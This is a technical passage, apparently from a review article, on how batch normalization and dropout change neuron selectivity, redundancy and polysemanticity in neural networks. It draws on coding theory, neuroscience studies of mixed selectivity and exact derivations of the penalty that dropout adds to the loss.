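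Channels were substantially less selective with batch normalization than without it, when a large fraction had high selectivity. Mutual information was higher with batch normalization. It measures, in bits, how much a neuron's activation reveals about the class of an image, and a neuron can score well on it by responding to several classes. The paper shows both differences in charts but does not give their sizes in the text.

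Morcos and colleagues inferred that batch normalization favors neurons with information about several classes over neurons that concentrate on one. This does not necessarily make neurons more polysemantic, because several classes can share a single feature.

### Why low selectivity does not imply polysemanticity

The following table lists five imaginary neurons in a network trained on CIFAR-10. Each neuron has an activation of 6 on every image of its listed classes and 0 on all other images. All ten classes are equally common.

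| What the neuron responds to | Classes that activate it | Selectivity | Mutual information | Polysemantic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat faces | Cats | 1.0 | 0.47 bits | No |
| Wheels | Cars, trucks | 0.8 | 0.72 bits | No |
| Frogs and ship hulls | Frogs, ships | 0.8 | 0.72 bits | Yes |
| Fur | Cats, deer, dogs, horses | 0.5 | 0.97 bits | No |
| Horizontal edges | All ten | 0 | 0 bits | No |

The wheel neuron and the frog-and-ship neuron have the same score, although only one of them is polysemantic. The fur neuron is monosemantic but less selective than the frog-and-ship neuron. A neuron that detects edges in every kind of image has no class selectivity but can still represent a single feature. A selectivity of 1 does not guarantee monosemanticity either, since a neuron might respond to two unrelated properties that both occur only in pictures of cats.

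Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalization lowers neurons' class selectivity and raises their mutual information. This would happen if polysemantic neurons that respond to both frogs and ships replaced neurons that respond to cat faces. It would also happen if the replacements responded only to fur, a single feature that several classes share, and so were not polysemantic. Morcos and colleagues acknowledge that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features in general.

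A change in baseline activation could also contribute. If a channel's average activation is 6 on cats and 0 on everything else, adding 3 to every activation lowers its selectivity from 1 to 0.5, though the channel still distinguishes cats just as well. Batch normalization usually applies its learned shift before the ReLU, so a positive shift would raise the baseline. It would also make the ReLU cut off fewer values, which could preserve more information about the class. The experiment does not separate the effect of such a shift from a real change in what the channels respond to.

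High selectivity can be misleading too. Gale and colleagues, whose 2020 study questioned object detectors found by network dissection, also examined the index in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. In its fc7 layer, 1,487 of the 2,239 neurons they tested scored above 0.9, but none responded more strongly to every image of one class than to every other image. (AlexNet normally has dropout on this layer, but the study had no version without dropout for comparison.)

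One neuron in fc6 had an index of 0.92 for monarch butterflies. Its average activation was 39 on butterflies, which implies about 1.6 on other images. But it didn't respond to 72 of the 1,241 butterfly pictures, and at the threshold that best distinguished butterflies from other images, more than 99% of the images above the threshold showed something else. Butterflies made up less than 0.2% of the images, so even a modest false alarm rate would produce more false alarms than there were butterflies, but the neuron is still a poor butterfly detector. The index compares averages, so a neuron that doesn't respond to most images can score close to 1 despite many exceptions.

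A neuron's selectivity is also a poor predictor of how much the network needs it overall. In the digit classifiers, the rank correlation between a neuron's selectivity and the damage from deleting it was only 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 networks, deleting less selective channels tended to do more harm (a rank correlation of −0.428), mostly because of the early layers. Networks can also learn to work with less selectivity. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) penalized selectivity directly and reduced it by a factor of 2.5 in one classifier without lowering test accuracy.

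### A stricter test for single-class neurons

Gale, Martin and Bowers call their single-class neurons "local codes". A neuron counts as a local code if its activations for one class are separated from all its other activations by a gap of more than 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. Most local codes switch on for their class, but some switch off.

The butterfly neuron fails this test because its activation is zero for some butterflies. But a neuron can pass the test with a low class-selectivity index. If its activations lie between 0.60 and 0.66 for one class and between 0.48 and 0.54 for all others, the gap between the ranges is 0.06 and the index is only about 0.1. So a rise in local codes under dropout and a fall in the index under batch normalization are different kinds of result, even apart from the difference in training method.

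Classes and features also correspond more closely in the artificial task than in photographs. The strings in a class share a block of ones, which is the only property that reliably identifies the class, so a neuron that isolates the class has probably learned to detect its block. When the researchers randomly changed some of the ones in these blocks to zeros, local codes became rarer, and they disappeared when about 40% of the block was zeros.

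### Do copies explain the extra local codes?

At high dropout rates, copying explains the number of local codes fairly well. As dropout increased, the networks seem to have added enough copies to keep roughly one working neuron per class. Multiplying the average number of local codes by the share of neurons that survive a training step gives about 13 surviving local codes at a dropout rate of 20%, 10 at 50%, 10 at 70% and 7 at 90%.

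Copying only partly fits these results. It should produce more local codes at a dropout rate of 20% than without dropout, but the average number fell from 18.4 to 16.1. With more than 200 networks at each rate, that difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Copies also cannot fully explain the networks' robustness. At a dropout rate of 90%, there were about seven local codes per class. Even if the classes shared them equally, dropout would remove all of a class's copies at once in about 46% of training steps, so other neurons must also have carried information about the classes. At least one network trained at this rate had no local codes and still classified every string correctly, so heavy dropout can encourage single-class copies but does not require them.

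Dropout may also favor local codes by suppressing patterns that need many neurons to be active together. *Interpreting and Boosting Dropout from a Game-Theoretic View* (2020) argues that dropout suppresses these patterns because the whole set of neurons rarely survives. At a dropout rate of 50%, a pattern that needs ten particular neurons survives in only about one training step in a thousand. This would favor features that depend on few neurons, even if the network made no copies. It would not suppress a feature spread thinly across many neurons, since losing half of them would weaken the signal without destroying it.

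### Evidence for copies in image classifiers

*Exploring higher-order neural network node interactions with total correlation* (2024) used total correlation to test for redundancy in pairs of digit classifiers, one trained with dropout and one without. Total correlation is zero when neurons vary independently and rises as they share more information. It increased with depth in both kinds of network, and dropout made the increase larger in later layers. Neurons could share information because they duplicate one another or because they form a mixed code, and total correlation cannot distinguish the two.

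Dreyer and colleagues found more specific evidence of copying. They trained image classifiers on about two dozen ImageNet classes, with and without 40% dropout, and scored the neurons in the second-to-last layer separately for clarity and redundancy. Both scores use the 50 images that activate a neuron most strongly. Clarity measures how similar in meaning these images are to one another, and redundancy measures how closely they resemble those of the most similar other neuron.

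In VGG networks, an older convolutional design, dropout increased both scores. One neuron in a network without dropout responded to feathers and to sunsets, while its closest match in the dropout network responded only to flamingo feathers. The scores barely changed in ResNets, so the effect depends on the architecture. Dreyer and colleagues also point out that the redundancy score is limited because two neurons can have similar meanings without being able to replace each other. For example, zebra stripes and fish stripes look alike, but a classifier needs to tell them apart.

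If dropout makes networks copy features across neurons, neurons should become clearer and more redundant, but this would not explain why AlexNet's conv5 layer lost interpretable units under channel dropout. One conjecture is that conv5 had too little room for copies, and a separate experiment by Dreyer and colleagues fits it. They compared networks that only had to tell animals from objects with networks that had to name each class. The harder task generally lowered redundancy and raised polysemanticity, as one would expect if it used up spare neurons. They did not vary dropout rate and task difficulty together, which would test whether dropout produces copies when a layer has spare neurons and mixed features when it has few.

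## Why does coding theory expect dropout to spread features across neurons?

Coding theory studies how to send messages reliably over links that lose or corrupt parts of them. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, applied it to neural networks, treating a layer with dropout as an unreliable link. They argued that training with dropout should produce redundant codes, and that spreading information over several neurons discourages monosemantic ones. The step from dropout to redundancy has good mathematical support, but the step from redundancy to polysemantic neurons is weaker, because a network can also become redundant by duplicating monosemantic neurons.

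### A dropout layer as an erasure channel

In coding theory, a channel is any link that carries symbols from a sender to a receiver, possibly with errors. Its capacity is the highest rate, in bits per use, at which some code can send messages with an arbitrarily small chance of error. An erasure channel delivers each symbol intact with probability $1-p$ and otherwise replaces it with a mark meaning "lost". The receiver can therefore see which symbols are missing, and the capacity is $1-p$ times that of an error-free channel.

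Dropout differs from this in one respect: a neuron that drops out sends a zero instead of a special mark, and a zero could also be a genuine activation. Marshall and Kirchner proved that the difference hardly matters. Suppose a layer has $m$ independent neurons and each can take $2^c$ distinguishable values, so that it carries $c$ bits without dropout. With dropout rate $p$ (they write $D$), the capacity of the layer lies between two bounds:

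$$m(1-p)\log_2(2^c-1) \;\le\; C_{\text{dropout}} \;\le\; m(1-p)\,c$$

Dropout's capacity is at most that of the erasure channel, because a receiver on the erasure channel can reproduce dropout exactly by replacing every "lost" mark with a zero. Any code that works with dropout therefore also works over the erasure channel.

The lower bound comes from a code that never uses the value zero. Any zero that arrives must then come from dropout, so the layer behaves like an erasure channel with one fewer value per neuron. If each neuron has 256 values, losing one reduces its content from 8 bits to about 7.994. The bound is therefore very close to $C(1-p)$, where $C = mc$ is the capacity without dropout.

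Real networks seldom meet the condition in the lower bound. ReLU neurons output zero for many inputs, and the next layer can't distinguish those zeros from zeros caused by dropout. A network could avoid the problem by learning positive biases, but the theorem only shows that a good code exists, not that training finds it.

### Losing information over many layers

Suppose a network passes 100 features through ten dropout layers at a rate of 10%, with one neuron for each feature in every layer. Each layer loses an average of a tenth of the remaining features, so about 35 reach the end on average. In general, if a code without redundancy starts with $C$ features and the dropout rate is $p$, an average of $C(1-p)^N$ features remain after $N$ layers.

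With an error-correcting code, each layer can rebuild the whole message from the surviving neurons and encode it again before the next round of dropout. Marshall and Kirchner argue that the network then retains $C(1-p)$ however deep it is. For ten layers at a dropout rate of 10%, that is 90% of $C$, compared with 35% without error correction.

They proved the capacity result for one dropout layer only. The step to many layers comes from research on chains of relays, each of which receives a message and sends it on. Relays were already known to preserve the capacity of a single link if they decode and re-encode the message at every step, but this requires long blocks of symbols. In *On Capacity of Line Networks*, Niesen, Fragouli and Tuninetti (2007) proved that if every relay handles blocks of a fixed length and the chain grows without limit, the only information that survives is what a code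 can send with zero probability of error. Under dropout no such information exists, because all the neurons in a layer could drop out at once. Niesen and colleagues also proved that it is enough for the block length to grow with the logarithm of the number of links to avoid this loss.

In a neural network the block is the layer, so the layer only needs to be moderately wide. A layer of 100 neurons with a dropout rate of 10% keeps 90 on average, but if it stored 90 features, it would fail whenever dropout removed more than 10 neurons. If it stores 80, in a code that can rebuild them from any 80 neurons, it fails in fewer than one pass in a thousand. At the same dropout rate, a layer of 1,000 neurons can safely store 850.

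The relays in this theory make no mistakes of their own, whereas dropout also removes the neurons that do the rebuilding. *Biological error correction codes generate fault-tolerant neural networks* (Zlokapa, Tan and colleagues, 2022) addresses fault tolerance, which means computing reliably with unreliable parts. It describes a construction for ReLU neurons that sometimes fail and output zero, much as they do under dropout. The construction repeats each value, takes the median of the repeats with neurons that can also fail, and nests this procedure inside itself. If the neurons' failure rate is below a certain threshold, this can make errors as rare as desired. A network can therefore, in principle, use copies to correct the damage from dropout as it computes.

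### Why mixing can beat copying

The argument for mixed codes is that they use neurons more efficiently. Suppose a layer has to store two features, $a$ and $b$, on four neurons, and the decoder has a record of which neurons dropped out. The layer could copy each feature and store $(a, a, b, b)$, but this fails if both copies of one feature drop out. If it stores the mixed code $(a, b, a+b, a-b)$ instead, the decoder can recover both features from any two surviving neurons. For example, half the sum of $a+b$ and $a-b$ is $a$, and half their difference is $b$.

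| Neurons lost | Possible combinations | Copied code keeps both features | Mixed code keeps both features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At a dropout rate of 50%, all 16 combinations are equally likely, so both features survive with probability 9/16 (56%) in the copied code and 11/16 (69%) in the mixed code. At a rate of 20%, these probabilities are 92% and 97%.

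The advantage over copying comes entirely from cases where two neurons are lost at once, because copying already protects against the loss of one as well as any code can. This agrees with the theory of frames, which are sets of vectors with more members than the space has dimensions. *Frame potential for finite-dimensional Banach spaces* (2018) cites a result that certain evenly balanced frames minimize the error from losing one coordinate. The copied code is one of these frames, but it lacks the stricter balance needed to minimize the error from losing two.

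The mixed code retains more features on average than the copied code when the dropout rate is below 50%, and fewer when it is above. When only one neuron survives, the copied code always retains one of the two features, while the mixed code may be left with a sum or difference that gives neither. At a dropout rate of 80%, the mixed code retains 0.57 features on average and the copied code 0.72. At 50%, both retain 1.5, and the capacity of the layer, $4(1-p)$ features, equals the two features it has to store.

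Similarly, Gale, Martin and Bowers found that the number of single-class neurons fell at a low dropout rate and rose at high ones. The similarity could be a coincidence, since their networks had a different task and only one class was present at a time.

The advantage of mixing grows with the size of the layer. In a layer of 1,000 neurons with a dropout rate of 50%, a network that copies features needs seven copies of each to keep the chance of losing any given feature below 1%, so the layer has room for 142 features. With a mixed code that can rebuild every feature from any 460 neurons, the same layer can store 460 features and recover all of them more than 99% of the time. Such codes exist, at least with exact arithmetic. *Expansions from frame coefficients with erasures* (2016) calls them full spark frames, meaning that any subset with at least as many coordinates as there are features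 determines all the features.

All these figures assume a decoder that adjusts its calculation to which neurons are missing. If the first two neurons of the small mixed code drop out, the decoder must average the other two to find $a$, but if the last two drop out, it can read $a$ directly. The next layer of an ordinary network applies the same weights whichever neurons drop out, and for a fixed decoder like this, the comparison depends on the exact penalty that dropout adds to the loss.

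### Covariance spectra under dropout

Marshall and Kirchner trained an image autoencoder at several dropout rates to see whether networks learn redundant codes. Its encoder was a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, pretrained on ImageNet. Their description of the training is inconsistent. The main text refers to an autoencoder trained on ImageNet without dropout, but the methods section gives CIFAR-10 as the dataset and a dropout rate of 20%.

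They examined the covariance matrix of each layer, which measures how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. Its eigenvalues, sorted from largest to smallest, give the variance along successive perpendicular directions in the layer. If a few directions carry nearly all the variance, the eigenvalues fall quickly. They fitted a power law to this decline, in which the $k$-th eigenvalue is proportional to $k^\alpha$. A more negative $\alpha$ means a faster decline.

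Without dropout, $\alpha$ was just below −1 in the early layers, rose above −1 in the middle of the network and fell to −1 or lower at the end. Higher dropout rates generally made $\alpha$ more negative. At a dropout rate of 20%, it stayed close to −1 throughout the network, which neuroscientists have also found in the visual cortex of mice and macaques.

In the middle and late layers, the spectrum also departed from a power law and looked more like a step, especially at the higher dropout rate. A linear error-correcting code would be expected to produce a step, because a fixed number of directions carry the message and the rest carry nothing. The steps weren't sharp, and Marshall and Kirchner suggest that the networks learned partly nonlinear codes, but they did not identify them.

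A fast decline doesn't prove redundancy, because a layer that discards information also leaves many directions empty. Another measurement makes information loss a less likely explanation for the autoencoder. Projections of a layer's activations onto randomly chosen directions explained more of the variation in the input at higher dropout rates, so some information about the input had become easier to read from an arbitrary combination of neurons.

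They tested error correction more directly by training a very deep network to preserve part of its input under dropout. A second network estimated the mutual information between the input and each layer. After training, the estimate did not show the exponential decline expected of a code without redundancy.

The number of bits in that test is hard to interpret. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, proved that for continuous inputs the mutual information remains infinite under ordinary dropout, because there is always some chance that no neuron drops out. Any finite estimate therefore depends on the estimation method as much as on the network. The capacity theorem avoids this problem by allowing each neuron only a finite number of values. The contrast between trained and untrained behavior may still be informative, since a network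 that lost information about its input after a few layers should score lower on any reasonable estimate. Adilova and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the mutual information is finite when dropout uses Gaussian noise instead of zeros, so repeating the test with Gaussian dropout would give results that are easier to interpret.

### From redundancy to polysemantic neurons

None of these measurements distinguishes mixed neurons from clean ones, even if dropout makes networks redundant. The next table gives the covariance eigenvalues of four codes, assuming the features vary independently with variance 1. The third code is the mixed code from the four-neuron example, with the sum and difference divided by $\sqrt{2}$ so that every neuron has the same variance.

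| Code on four neurons | Covariance eigenvalues | Redundant? | Polysemantic neurons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(a, b, c, d)$ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | No | No |
| $(a, a, b, b)$ | 2, 2, 0, 0 | Yes | No |
| $(a, b, \tfrac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \tfrac{a-b}{\sqrt2})$ | 2, 2, 0, 0 | Yes | Yes |
| $(a, b, 0, 0)$ | 1, 1, 0, 0 | No | No |

The copied code and the mixed code have the same spectrum because one is a rotation of the other, and rotating a layer never changes its covariance eigenvalues. Rotation also doesn't change the average results of the random projections, because their directions are equally likely to point anywhere. An exact mutual-information test would also give the same value for both codes.

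Marshall and Kirchner compare three codes, which they call monosemantic, polysemantic and superposition, and infer that dropout discourages monosemantic neurons. In their illustration, dropout corrupts the monosemantic and superposition codes, while the polysemantic code recovers. But their monosemantic code has no spare copies of its features. A monosemantic code with spare copies would also recover from losing a neuron.

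Their use of "superposition" can also be misleading. In the illustration, they define it as a one-to-many relation between inputs and activation patterns, although elsewhere they use the word in its usual sense. Their polysemantic code corresponds to a redundant mixed code, which need not involve superposition in the usual sense. The illustration is therefore not evidence that dropout leads a layer to store either more or fewer features than it has neurons.

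Efficiency could still be a reason to expect mixing, but only in a crowded layer. With 1,000 neurons and a dropout rate of 50%, a network that needs 100 features has room for enough copies of each to withstand dropout, but one that needs 400 does not. The theorem limits what any code can achieve but doesn't predict which code training will find. For AlexNet's conv5, which seems short of space, the loss of interpretable units under channel dropout is better evidence of mixing than the theorem, because network dissection examines the neurons directly.

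A wide network can also copy large groups of neurons instead of single ones. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) reports that in the final representation of a wide enough, well-trained network, any two sufficiently large groups of neurons, called clones, contain nearly the same information, apart from small independent noise. The layer would be redundant whether each neuron in a clone represented one feature or several.

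Later papers have nonetheless treated the link to polysemanticity as established. Bereska and colleagues credit Marshall and Kirchner with showing that dropout induces polysemanticity, although in Bereska's own experiments dropout reduced the number of effective features. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) assume that polysemantic codes favor redundancy. They remove neurons from medical language models until the answer to a question changes, and treat the question as outside the model's specialty if the answer changes early. The method detected such questions better than the alternatives they tried, but it would work equally well if the redundancy came from duplicate neurons rather than polysemantic ones.

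### Mixed selectivity in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have long explained mixed neurons as protection against noise. They say a neuron has mixed selectivity when it responds to a combination of variables, such as the shape and color of an object. *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) compares codes made of such neurons with pure codes, in which each neuron responds to one value of one feature.

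Four neurons can encode objects that are either square or triangular and either red or blue in two ways. A pure code has one neuron each for square, triangle, red and blue, so two neurons are active for any object. A mixed code has one neuron for each combination, such as red squares, so only one is active. In both codes, changing an object's color switches one neuron off and another on, so the patterns for the two colors are equally far apart. The mixed code uses half the energy, measured as the sum of squared activities.

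More generally, suppose there are $K$ features with $n$ values each, and each neuron responds to one combination of $O$ feature values. The squared distance between the most similar patterns, divided by the energy, is

$$\frac{\Delta^2}{P} = \frac{2O}{K}$$

The ratio rises with the amount of mixing. At equal energy, noise is less likely to make one pattern look like another when the patterns are further apart. In simulations with Gaussian noise on every neuron, mixed codes made fewer errors than pure ones, and Johnston and colleagues estimate that the difference can reach several orders of magnitude.

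Mixing in this way can require many more neurons. For three features with ten values each, a pure code needs 30 neurons and a fully mixed code needs 1,000. Johnston and colleagues found that mixed codes were often still better when they counted the energy needed to maintain neurons as well as the energy used for activity. Pure codes did better when total energy was low and large errors were weighted more heavily than small ones, because a fully mixed code's errors are random and may be far from the true value.

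The researchers also found mixed neurons in recordings from monkeys, in a task where the mixing did not help a linear readout guide behavior. They take this as a sign that brains use mixed selectivity for reliability in general. The work is good evidence that mixing can protect a code, but for a different kind of mixing from the one in $(a, b, a+b, a-b)$.

The benefit comes from combining features nonlinearly. A red-square neuron responds to red squares but not to red triangles or blue squares, so someone inspecting it might reasonably call it monosemantic. A neuron that carries $a+b$ responds to either feature alone, like a polysemantic neuron in an artificial network that responds to two unrelated things. The review *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* says that linear mixing lacks the advantages of nonlinear mixing and that researchers have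 found little linear mixing in brain recordings.

The effect of rotating a code also depends on the type of noise. Independent Gaussian noise of equal variance on every neuron has the same strength in every direction, so rotation changes neither the distances between patterns nor the number of errors. Dropout acts along the neuron axes, so rotation can change how much of the message dropout destroys. If we apply 20% dropout to the four neurons for shape and color, and again tell the decoder which neurons are missing, the pure code identifies the object with certainty 92% of the time. The mixed code does so 90% of the time, because only one of its neurons is active for each object and dropout can easily remove it.

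Copying also works better against failures than against Gaussian noise. Zlokapa and colleagues point out that adding copies suppresses failures to zero exponentially, whereas averaging $N$ copies reduces Gaussian noise only by a factor of $\sqrt{N}$. To deal with Gaussian noise, they use a code modeled on grid cells, brain cells whose firing repeats at regular intervals as an animal moves. Gaussian noise therefore gives an animal's brain a reason to do more than copy, and a network trained with dropout may not have that reason.

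## Does the penalty that dropout adds to the loss ask for mixed neurons?

Training with dropout minimizes the average loss over random choices of which neurons to drop, and the next layer applies the same weights whichever neurons are missing. For a simple linear network, this average equals the usual loss plus a penalty on the weights that has an exact formula. The penalty favors dividing the work equally among the neurons. It favors mixed neurons only when neurons that each carry one feature can't divide the work equally.

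### Deriving the penalty

Take an autoencoder with one hidden layer and no activation function. Its inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the features. They have mean 0 and variance 1, and they are uncorrelated. Neuron $j$ has a list of weights $u_j$, one for each feature, and its activation $h_j = u_j \cdot x$ is the weighted sum of the features. The weights are tied, which means that each neuron writes to the output with the same weights it uses to read the input:

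$$x' = \sum_j h_j u_j$$

As before, dropout multiplies each activation by a random number, here called $m_j$, with mean 1 and variance $p/(1-p)$. Four steps give the average loss:

1. Fix one input. Since $m_j$ has mean 1, the average output over all random choices is $x'$, the output of the full network.
2. The average squared distance from a random quantity to a fixed target is the squared distance from its mean to the target, plus its variance. The average loss for this input is therefore the usual error $\lVert x-x'\rVert^2$ plus the variance of the output.
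3. Dropout gives each activation a variance of $\tfrac{p}{1-p}h_j^2$. At a dropout rate of 50%, for example, an activation of 3 becomes either 0 or 6, which gives a variance of 9. Neuron $j$ contributes $m_j h_j u_j$ to the output, so it adds a variance of $\tfrac{p}{1-p}h_j^2\lVert u_j\rVert^2$, where $\lVert u_j\rVert^2$ is the sum of its squared weights. The neurons drop out independently, so their variances add up.
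4. Now average over all inputs. Squaring the weighted sum $h_j$ produces products of different features, which average to zero because the features are uncorrelated, and squares of single features, which average to 1. The average of $h_j^2$ is therefore $\lVert u_j\rVert^2$.

The result is

$$\text{average loss} = \mathbb{E}\lVert x-x'\rVert^2 + \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \lVert u_j\rVert^4$$

Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2017), in *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, derived a penalty of this kind for the problem of writing one matrix as a product of two others. The fourth power appears because the penalty involves two sets of weights for each neuron, one for its input and one for its output. Linear regression has only one set of weights, and Srivastava and colleagues showed that applying dropout to its inputs adds an L2 penalty, scaled by how much each input varies.

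### Equal loads on clean and mixed neurons

We call $\lVert u_j\rVert^2$ the load on neuron $j$. Feature $i$ reaches its own output through neuron $j$ with strength $u_{ji}^2$, so perfect reconstruction requires these strengths to add up to 1 over all neurons for every feature. The loads then add up to the number of features. The penalty is the sum of the squared loads, which is smallest for a fixed total load when all loads are equal.

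The next table compares codes for two features, $a$ and $b$. All of the codes allow perfect reconstruction, with weights rescaled where necessary. The penalties omit the factor $p/(1-p)$, which is 1 at a dropout rate of 50%.

| Code | Load on each neuron | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain: $a$, $b$ | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Rotated: $a+b$, $a-b$ | 1, 1 | 2 |
| One feature copied: $a$, $a$, $b$ | ½, ½, 1 | 1.5 |
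| Three directions at 120 degrees | ⅔, ⅔, ⅔ | 1.33 |
| Both features copied: $a$, $a$, $b$, $b$ | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 |
| Mixed: $a$, $b$, $a+b$, $a-b$ | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 |

The dropout penalty is the same for the plain and rotated codes on two neurons, and the same for copying and mixing on four. The mixed code did better on four neurons in the coding-theory comparison because the decoder was given the positions of the missing neurons.

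Mixing wins on three neurons. If one feature has two neurons and the other has one, the single neuron carries twice the load of the others. Three neurons whose weights point 120 degrees apart divide the work equally, and all or all but one of them must respond to both features. (The triangle code described earlier stored three features on two neurons, whereas here three neurons share two features.)

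When all features are equally important and there are at least as many neurons as features, the best clean code has a penalty at most 12.5% above the minimum. The gap is that large when two features are copied across three neurons. With five neurons for two features it is about 4%, and it disappears whenever every feature can have the same number of neurons. So this penalty favors mixed neurons very little in a wide layer.

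The penalty also gives little reason to avoid mixing. Every four-neuron code with a cost of 1 consists of two pairs of neurons. The two neurons in a pair are at right angles, and each pair can point in any direction. The copied code is the special case in which both pairs line up with the features. Nothing in the linear model's loss pushes a network that starts from random weights toward that case, because rotating uncorrelated inputs of equal variance doesn't change the loss.

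In the table, the penalty also falls as neurons are added, from 2 to 1.33 to 1. Dropout's penalty therefore doesn't push a network to use fewer neurons. *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization* (2017) makes the same point about matrix factorization in general.

### The equalization theorem

*On the Implicit Bias of Dropout* (Mianjy, Arora and Vidal, 2018) proved that the preference for equal loads determines the solution. In a linear autoencoder with tied weights, all neurons have weight vectors of equal length at every local minimum of the dropout loss, however small the dropout rate. If the incoming and outgoing weight vectors can differ, the product of their lengths is the same for all neurons at every global minimum.

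The theorem assumes squared error, uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, and one hidden layer without an activation function. The target output can be any linear function of the inputs that tied weights can approximate, so a task may depend more on some features than on others.

The proof for tied weights considers two neurons with unequal loads. Rotating them slightly into each other leaves the output unchanged but brings their loads closer together, which lowers the penalty, so weights with unequal loads can't be at a minimum. If the neuron with the smaller load is unused, the rotation gives it a copy of the other neuron's feature. If it already carries a different feature, both neurons become mixed.

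Unequal features can therefore make mixing necessary even when there is one neuron for each feature. Suppose that the output should contain $a$ at full strength and $b$ at a lower strength, and that the layer has two neurons and a dropout rate of 50%. The formula that Mianjy and colleagues derived for the best network gives these results:

| Desired strength of $b$ | Strengths of $a$ and $b$ in the output | What the two neurons carry |
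|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | One feature each, or any rotation of this |
| 0.8 | 0.55 and 0.35 | Both neurons carry both features |
| 0.2 | 0.67 and 0 | Both neurons carry $a$ |

In the middle row, a clean code can't be a minimum, because it would put a larger load on the neuron for $a$. But mixing lowers the average loss only slightly, from 0.82 for the best clean code to 0.81. In the last row, the network no longer represents the weaker feature and uses both neurons as copies for the stronger one.

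The outputs are weaker than the task requires because shrinking the weights reduces the penalty, though it adds some reconstruction error. Shrinkage also narrows the gap between copying and mixing. For two equally important features on three neurons at a dropout rate of 50%, the total loss is 0.83 with one feature copied and 0.80 with the features mixed along three directions 120 degrees apart. The difference is about 4%, compared with 12.5% without shrinkage.

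Mianjy and colleagues checked the theorem by training linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden neurons. The neurons' loads quickly became equal, and faster at higher dropout rates. *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization* (2019) extends the analysis to linear networks with more layers, but fully describes the best networks only for a subclass of problems. It leaves nonlinear activation functions as an open question.

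In the AlexNet that Zhou, Sun and colleagues trained with channel dropout, no single conv5 unit mattered much to any class. Equal loads would help to explain this, but not why so many of those units stopped being interpretable, since clean copies can have equal loads too.

### What changes with a ReLU

The first three steps of the derivation don't require the hidden neurons to be linear. For a ReLU layer followed by a linear output, the penalty is

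$$\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j \lVert u_j\rVert^2\,\mathbb{E}[h_j^2]$$

where $u_j$ now contains only the outgoing weights. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, derived this formula without assuming uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, which they call a strong assumption. They argue that dropout still favors nearly equal contributions from all neurons. In small networks that learned to tell handwritten fours from sevens, contributions were indeed more equal at higher dropout rates.

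The equalization theorem does not extend to ReLU networks, because its proof relies on rotations that leave the output unchanged, and rotations generally change the output of a ReLU network. As a result, the dropout penalty can discourage mixed neurons.

Suppose that $a$ and $b$ are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The plain code passes through a ReLU unchanged, and its penalty is 0.67. The rotated code needs a positive bias on the neuron for $a-b$ to keep the value from going negative. Dropout multiplies this bias along with the signal, which raises the penalty to 1.17. Without the ReLU, the rotated code would need no bias, and its penalty would also be 0.67.

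The bias adds 0.5 to the penalty no matter how rarely the features occur. If each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs, the penalty is 0.07 for the plain code and 0.57 for the rotated one. Dropout therefore penalizes the positive biases that Elhage and colleagues found in their toy networks. The calculation covers only one mixed code and assumes exact reconstruction, so a ReLU network might be able to mix features with a smaller penalty.

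Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Implicit regularization of dropout*, argue that the same penalty leads ReLU networks to learn copies of the same neuron. Suppose a network with two hidden neurons and one output should produce 2 on each of two inputs. The squared contributions add up to 4 if each neuron contributes 1 on both inputs, but to 8 if each neuron handles one input alone. More generally, when a single neuron could produce the desired output, the penalty is lowest when all neurons respond in the same way and each contributes an equal share of the output.

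Their experiments support this. They trained a network of 1,000 tanh neurons to imitate a network with one hidden neuron. The neurons' incoming weights ended up pointing in just two directions with dropout, but not without it. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, dropout also reduced the share of neurons with distinct incoming weights. Training with very small mini-batches also adds noise, but it did not produce the effect in a network where dropout did.

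Zhang and Xu measured how similar neurons are, so their results are evidence that neurons become copies of one another, but not that each neuron responds to a single feature. If a neuron responds to two unrelated features, its copies do too. Zhang and Xu also note that this clustering does not appear in networks trained on a single data point.

These formulas are exact only for squared error with dropout on the last hidden layer. Srivastava and colleagues say that a closed formula is hard to obtain for deep networks, or even for logistic regression, a simple classifier with no hidden layer. The formulas can still be good approximations in other cases. Zhang and Xu trained a digit classifier with two layers of weights on 1,000 images. Its test accuracy was over 88% both with dropout and with the penalty added directly instead, compared with 79% with neither. *Explicit Dropout* (2026), which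 develops deterministic penalties for transformers, also starts from the formula for two-layer networks.

### Co-adaptation and cleaner-looking features

The inventors of dropout expected it to do more than equalize loads. In *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012), they already aimed to break up co-adaptation, the reliance of neurons on particular other neurons. Srivastava and colleagues later compared co-adapted neurons to conspiracies, arguing that ten plots with five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to play their parts.

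The linear penalty doesn't support this expectation. It is the same for both codes, even though the neurons depend on each other only in the rotated code, where reading $a$ correctly requires the $b$ in one neuron to cancel the $b$ in the other. Losing a neuron from the plain code removes one feature completely, while losing one from the rotated code leaves half of each feature plus some interference, but the average squared error is equal.

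Arora and colleagues conclude that dropout prevents co-adaptation, contrary to an earlier paper by Helmbold and Long, but they use "co-adaptation" to mean that a few neurons dominate the output. A network can avoid this and still consist of neurons that rely on one another to cancel unwanted features.

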